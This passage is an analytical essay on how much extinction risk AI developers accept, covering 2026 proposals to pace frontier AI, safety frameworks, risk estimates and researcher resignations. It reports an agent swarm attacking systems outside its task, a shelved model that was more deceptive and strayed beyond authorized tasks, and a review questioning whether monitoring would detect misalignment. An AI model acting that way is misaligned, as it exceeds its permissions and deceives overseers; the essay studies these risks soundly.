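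Amodei made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, which could happen too fast for people to control them. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought a more capable swarm with similar goals could cause catastrophic damage.

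His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with close attention to verification.

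Anthropic committed to the evaluators whether or not other companies did. This step makes the others more credible, because a company's promise to stop when its rivals do means little if nobody can see what those rivals are doing. Amodei wanted to gain a year or two for safety research. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

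Amodei proposes slowing down but rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. In his November essay, he gives three reasons to continue: the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic stopped believing that, he writes, "we would stop". Unlike a promise to stop if others do, this commitment would apply even if rivals carried on. But it depends on the company's own judgment, so it is exposed to the unilateralist's curse. Amodei also attaches no probability to it. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei was calling for legislation that included speed limits.

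In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that in September Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that everyone joined might preserve its lead. That is a reason for someone outside the industry to set the limits, though it doesn't make the proposal a bad one. Ronacher also has doubts about the evaluators, because METR, which Amodei names as an example, has close ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

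### The antitrust suit

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

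Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

If the court agreed with the plaintiffs, the companies could not legally agree to slow down together, and a company that slowed down alone might lose its place to a less careful rival. The plaintiffs' concern is reasonable, because companies could use safety as an excuse to protect their profits. Their lead lawyer went further and warned that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety. A law that applied to every company would address both concerns. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked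 the US government to mediate, or at least allow, talks between the companies.

### Limits on capability

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and wanted companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and thought every leading company should be willing to commit to the same (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

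That commitment is clear about a choice between a dangerous superintelligence and none, but less clear about the choice in the rival example, where the developer's alternative to a dangerous system is a more dangerous one built by somebody else. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive, because a limit that moves only after a company has proved its safeguards could still delay a launch for years. But the criticism is fair for any version that lets companies move the limits whenever they choose.

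OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures earlier in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as admitting that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. In the race model, such openness by itself makes things worse, but the companies need a common measure to agree on limits.

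On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He described a scheme in which each company would adopt common limits and commit not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Because each company would do this individually, the scheme may be easier to defend against an antitrust claim than a joint agreement, though the companies would still be coordinating.

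In oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news site reports that Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw three drawbacks to using this measure as a limit. The measure misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code. Companies can shift the number by changing how they train or test. A cap would also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

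In his examples of the first problem, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, another way of expressing perplexity, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers themselves. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

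Neither company's proposal includes a probability of catastrophe. A limit on capability is easier to check than a 2% limit on extinction risk, but somebody still has to decide how much danger is acceptable at each level of capability. If the companies disagree about that, they could adopt the same measure and still want to stop at very different points.

### An international agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and want governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

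They have therefore drafted an agreement in which the two countries lead a worldwide coalition. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those that use more than 10²². The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took about four times as many operations. Members would also restrict research that could produce more capable AI with less computing power.

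The agreement doesn't require countries to trust each other, because governments can track the thousands of specialised chips needed to train an advanced model. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors and whistleblowers would look for secret projects. Members could impose sanctions on countries that refused to join and, if necessary, would disrupt attempts to build superintelligence.

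This would do much more to stop rivals than a promise between companies, but it has greater drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose some benefits of AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the system of control would create some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. Bostrom also raises the danger of authoritarian rule, and warns that a pause agreement could lead some countries to cheat and others to start a conflict by accusing them of cheating.

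They also concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. In November, Amodei welcomed a smaller step by the White House, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might help after an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country can build. Waiting for a stronger agreement would make secret projects harder to find, because chips will spread and better methods may need fewer of them.

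## What AI developers have said and done

Several AI company leaders and safety researchers at these companies have publicly estimated the chance of a catastrophe, but very few have said how high a chance they would accept.

### The estimates

Dario Amodei gave his best-known estimate of AI risk at a conference in Washington in September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), when the interviewer asked for his p(doom), Amodei said he hated the term, then put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance on their going "really, really well". These add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of a middling future. The question was about the destruction of humanity, but "really, really badly" could also cover a permanent dictatorship or an engineered plague with many survivors, so his estimate for extinction alone might be well below 25%.

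Elon Musk gave his figure at a conference in March 2024, where he said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that the chance was "about 10% or 20%". The two men's figures are therefore closer to one estimate than two. Hinton gave the same range on BBC radio that December, for human extinction within 30 years.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in November 2025, when he was leaving a charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. In it, he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future at a double-digit percentage. Evan Hubinger published his own estimate in September 2026.

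| Who | When | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, founder of xAI | March 2024 | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | None given |
| Hinton, formerly of Google | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Carlsmith, joining Anthropic | November 2025 | "Double-digit" | Humanity loses its whole future | None given |
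| Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |

Hubinger's estimate implies a higher annual risk than Hinton's because it covers a shorter period. If the risk is spread evenly, Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year, while Hinton's 10–20% over 30 years is between 0.35% and 0.74% a year.

Hubinger was also thinking of systems that don't exist yet. Nairobi Law Monthly reports that he called the risk from existing models "low". A year earlier, posting as evhub (2025), he wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models were fairly well aligned, meaning that they mostly pursue the goals people intend. He thought it was a close call whether he would rather trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of an average human. But he worried that the methods behind this success would fail on more capable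 systems.

The developers' figures are above the typical estimate among AI researchers, but they aren't outliers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The median answer was 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI advances in general, with or without a 100-year limit. The mean answers were about three times as high because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least 10%.

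The median for the third version, which covered only a failure to control advanced AI, was 10%. That is odd, because such a failure is only one way AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. No researcher contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version, but the wording alone seems to have doubled the typical answer. All these answers are three years old.

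### Who has named a limit?

Scott Aaronson was working at OpenAI when he published his Faust parameter of 0.02, the risk of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for knowledge alone. Few people have named a threshold while working at an AI company. He was a visiting safety researcher and had no power over what OpenAI released.

Musk came close at the 2024 conference, when he added that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. Someone who maximizes expected value and would go ahead at a 20% risk must think success is worth at least 25% more than the baseline. But Musk didn't say what he took the baseline to be, or whether he was defending his own decision to build AI or only welcoming a technology he expected anyway. In July 2025, Axios also reported, he said he had partly reconciled himself to a bad outcome because he would at least like to be alive to see it. Most other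 people would probably not share that benefit.

Carlsmith, who has given the clearest verdict on stated odds, doesn't believe that the medical, economic and other direct benefits of advanced AI currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence, at Anthropic or anywhere else. He thinks this is probably true even for someone entirely selfish, because a delay of a few years to improve safety would be better for that person too.

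Bostrom's approximate rule for waiting provides a check on Carlsmith's claim about selfish people. At a 10% risk and a death rate of 1% a year, waiting another year is worthwhile if it removes more than about 9% of the remaining risk. At the 2.5% death rate in Bostrom's model, it would have to remove more than about 22%. Carlsmith is therefore right about selfish people as long as safety research makes fairly good progress. He adds that his own case for waiting is stronger because he also cares about the long-term future.

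Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, described a different kind of limit when an interviewer asked him at what level of capability the company would halt. A reader quotes his answer under Carlsmith's post. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said that capability wouldn't decide it. He would continue with an extremely powerful system if he had a strong enough case that it wasn't trying to take over, and stop if a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. Between these cases, where nobody knows what the system wants, he would consider what a pause could accomplish. He would favour one if other companies or governments would respond by stopping too, but not if they would dismiss it and continue.

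Most of the dispute about AI risk concerns that grey area. Karnofsky's answer in it depends as much on politics as on danger, so it could lead to opposite decisions about two equally dangerous systems. This is a reasonable way to think about rivals, but it doesn't give outsiders a level of risk at which they could expect a company to stop.

Amodei's public answers leave his risk threshold unclear. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. He later promised to stop if Anthropic no longer believed it could build AI safely, but he gave no probability. In September, the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) complains that Amodei changed the subject and came closest to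 answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". Amodei had put it at 25% a year earlier. He may have lowered his estimate or been thinking of a narrower outcome. He may also regard 25% as not all that high, in which case his threshold could be well above most people's.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that he was leaving the industry.

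The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing on.

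Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate, which was not a company forecast, of more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His colleague Samuel Marks added that the more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

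Within days, Coxon's post had more than 100 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about a million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Amodei told CBS News that "we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

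Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. Americans had turned against AI data centres earlier in the year, partly over electricity prices, and were ready to believe the worst of the industry. He also describes how a belief can spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Coxon's reach is therefore not evidence that he was more right than Leike or Sharma, who gave much the same warning to far fewer people.

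Many readers suspected marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. But Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still owned some in OpenAI. Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the odds. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, points out that people in this field have been publishing the same fear since at least 2008, long before they had anything to sell.

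In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) considers the executives' sincerity irrelevant. She argues that talk of extinction lets companies avoid discussing the damage AI already does, for example through data centres and weapons. Her criticism is about what companies gain from this talk, so it would be just as true if the risk of extinction were 20% or zero.

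Newport, a computer scientist, criticizes the gamble itself in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent. He thinks the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, an agent that works unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few safety checks. He argues that companies could stop developing these agents and lose almost no revenue.

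If he is right, the threshold for building such agents should be very low, because people could have nearly all of AI's benefits without them. In the first formula, *V* would be barely higher than *B*. He probably underestimates what people would lose without these agents, since the persistence that makes an agent dangerous also makes it useful for long programming and research projects. But under his argument, developers must explain which benefits require the dangerous systems.

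In November, as Anthropic sold its shares, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its signatories include Steven Pinker, who thinks the extinction forecasts are baseless, and Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone. They can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its words without agreeing on how large the risk is.

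### Reasons for staying

Joe Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that Hubinger sincerely believes his figure and that many former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building. He says they feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

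The day after Coxon left the industry, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Axios quotes him as expecting people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without better alignment. He joined because of much the same fear that led Coxon to leave.

In his defence of joining Anthropic, Carlsmith says the world is probably better off with the company in it. A leading developer can study the most capable models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation, and he thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the AI race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He treats the value of his own work there as a separate question, and thinks it could do good even if the company did harm overall.

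Suppose a company raises the risk of extinction from 20% to 21%, and one safety researcher's work brings it down to 20.99%. The world would be better without the company but worse if only that researcher left. The argument for staying is weaker when applied to everyone at once. If all the employees who feared extinction left together, the company might lose much of its talent and its reputation for safety, and the extra percentage point of risk might disappear. Each employee can therefore be right to stay even though it would be better if they all left.

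Carlsmith considers a related objection, that each person in a race should act as they would want everyone to act. He replies that some competitors intend to continue regardless of what others do, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't cause them to hold back.

Goedecke describes a more ambitious defence, based on many researchers' belief that the first superintelligence will improve itself quickly enough to stop all the others, by hacking them or by force. Someone who believes this, and trusts their own team more than its rivals, has a reason to work as fast as possible. They may also think humanity needs a superintelligence to survive in the long run. These beliefs can justify a very high risk, but they are also convenient for anyone who already wanted to build a superintelligence.

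Financial interests make such reasoning harder to trust. A reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept Anthropic shares if his work might one day require him to argue against a launch. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but decided to take the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security and family. An Anthropic employee replied that he had never noticed his shares influencing him, and another reader pointed out that people often don't notice their own biases.

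Soares doesn't claim to know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology more safely than a competitor would. He argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. He says Anthropic's leaders have not done all they can to bring about a general halt.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) tries to infer the company's plan from its conduct. CA23 thinks Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control. It would then use its lead over rivals to pause for safety research, before finishing development and using the resulting AI to secure the world against other dangerous systems. This closely resembles Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and then pause. CA23's main practical objection is that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month, far short of the 1.3 years that Bostrom's main scenario typically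 required.

### What the safety frameworks limit

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The versions in use during 2025 all set limits on capability, and none stated a maximum probability of catastrophe.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined two levels, "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous and "Critical" for models that could open up new ones. A High model needed adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needed them during development as well. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined "critical capability levels", at which a model might pose a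 much greater risk of severe harm without further protection.

OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition specifies the outcome for a risk threshold but not the probability. The company also reserved the right, under several conditions, to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

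The companies write these rules themselves and can change them. In May 2025, Anthropic changed the security standard for ASL-3 about a week before announcing that it had put ASL-3 protections in place. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noticed that the standard no longer covered theft by employees who had any access to the systems that process a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt wasn't sure it was, because nobody outside the company knew how many employees had such access. He also objected to lowering a standard just before having to meet it.

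According to The Next Web, Anthropic went further in February 2026 and abandoned a commitment in the policy that had applied regardless of what its competitors did. A promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep is weak evidence of what risk the company will accept. Governments can impose limits that are harder to escape. According to the same article, the White House used national security powers in June to force two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide.

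### The case for a number

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare two kinds of limit in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A capability threshold is an ability that a model must not have without certain safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the risk itself, such as the largest acceptable increase in the chance of a particular attack. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because people ultimately care about risk, but much harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

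Suppose a company decides that a model may add at most one in 10,000 to the annual risk of an engineered pandemic. It estimates a 1% chance each year that some group will try to cause one, and finds that the model would raise the group's chance of success by 20 percentage points. Without safeguards, the model would add 1% × 20%, or one in 500, to the annual risk. To meet the limit, the safeguards have to block at least 95% of attempts to get the model's help. The company's rule for its engineers can then leave out the probability of a pandemic and require any model with this ability to have safeguards that stop at least 19 out of 20 such attempts.

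The same calculation shows the weakness of numerical limits. If the chance of an attempt is really 10% a year, those safeguards leave a risk of one in 1,000, ten times the limit. Nobody can measure that chance precisely, and a company that wants to release its model has a strong incentive to choose the lower figure. It may arrive at an estimate just under its own limit. The problem is worse for loss of control to a superintelligence, because there is no agreed list of factors to multiply.

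But a company that uses a capability rule also accepts some risk, and the rule doesn't specify how much. A company that demands 95% effectiveness has accepted the risk from the remaining 5%, and outsiders can't judge that decision if they see only the rule. If the company stated a risk limit, they could challenge its values and its estimates separately, which is what Kent wanted from the physicists at Brookhaven.

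Companies may also have less respectable reasons for avoiding a number. A company that published a maximum acceptable extinction risk of 1% would be announcing that it was willing to take a one-in-100 chance of killing everyone. Public anger over Hubinger's estimate, which was only a forecast, suggests how people would react. That is an argument for having someone else set the limit. Koessler and colleagues, like Campos and colleagues, think regulators should ultimately do it.

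### A shelved model and a "low" risk

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

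This is good evidence that an internal safety standard can stop a valuable product, even when competitors are releasing models every few weeks, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI's threshold for extinction. The company published no estimate of the model's danger, so outsiders can't tell whether it refused a risk of 1% or one in a million. The refusal was also temporary. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, and a delay of that length is more like waiting for Häggström's bridge to come down than giving up superintelligence.

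In a broader safety claim, Anthropic reported on its models as of July 2026 and judged the risk of catastrophic harm from their misalignment to be low. METR, the independent evaluation group that Benton was about to join, published a review of that claim on 20 October.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

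If a model is safe because it is weak, a stronger successor may not be, whereas safety that comes from good safeguards or well-understood training might carry over. METR's view fits with Hubinger's belief that the risk is low today and above 10% over the next decade. On that view, Anthropic's clean record should also do little to lower anyone's estimate of the risk from superintelligence.

A risk described only as "low" can't be compared with a threshold either. A nuclear regulator, a heart surgeon and Jain's colleagues might use the word for risks that differ by factors of thousands. Two people with thresholds of one in a million and 5% could accept every sentence of Anthropic's report and still disagree about whether the models should be in use.

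METR's criticisms show that outside review can find problems that a company's own report omits. But METR could examine only what Anthropic chose to share, and the company decides what happens next. Reviewers also need access to the latest systems. According to Nairobi Law Monthly, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from the British government's AI safety institute. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company's approach could be adequate if safety mainly requires care and operational excellence. If the technical problems go well beyond that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

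### What continuing to build reveals

Someone who believes a machine carries a 10% risk of extinction, and switches it on when nobody else would have built one, must have a threshold of at least 10%. The same reasoning may not apply to AI companies, but it would imply that Amodei accepts a 25% risk, because he once put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25% and is still building. If he maximized expected value and counted that outcome as zero, he would have to think success was worth at least a third more than not building.

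The inference fails if the developer expects rivals to build anyway, or hasn't yet reached the dangerous stage.

| What the developer believes | Risk if it stops | Risk if it continues | What continuing shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would build | 0% | 10% | A threshold of at least 10% |
| A rival would impose the same risk, and only one system will launch | 10% | 10% | Nothing about the threshold |
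| A rival would impose more risk, and going first would stop it | 20% | 10% | Nothing, since even someone who would accept no added risk could continue |
| Today's models are safe, and it will stop before building a dangerous one | 0% | 0% | Nothing yet |

Carlsmith's position is close to the third row, and Hubinger's description of current models as low-risk fits the fourth. But a developer who only wanted the money could say the same things and would behave much the same from day to day.

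Their behaviour would differ more when restraint became possible. A developer in the second or third row should want an effective general halt and be willing to give up profit to get one. Someone in the first row with a high threshold would prefer to continue even if every rival had stopped. The companies' proposals to slow down together are some evidence that rivalry is part of the reason they continue. Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment fits that explanation, but it would also fit a company that had become less willing to make sacrifices for safety. These motives would be easier to tell apart if a company had to choose whether to sign a workable agreement.

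Leaving a company reveals little about a person's threshold either. Coxon and Hubinger described the danger in similar terms and may both think a 10% risk of extinction is far too high. Hubinger thinks he can lower the risk from inside Anthropic, while Coxon decided this was no longer a good enough reason to stay.
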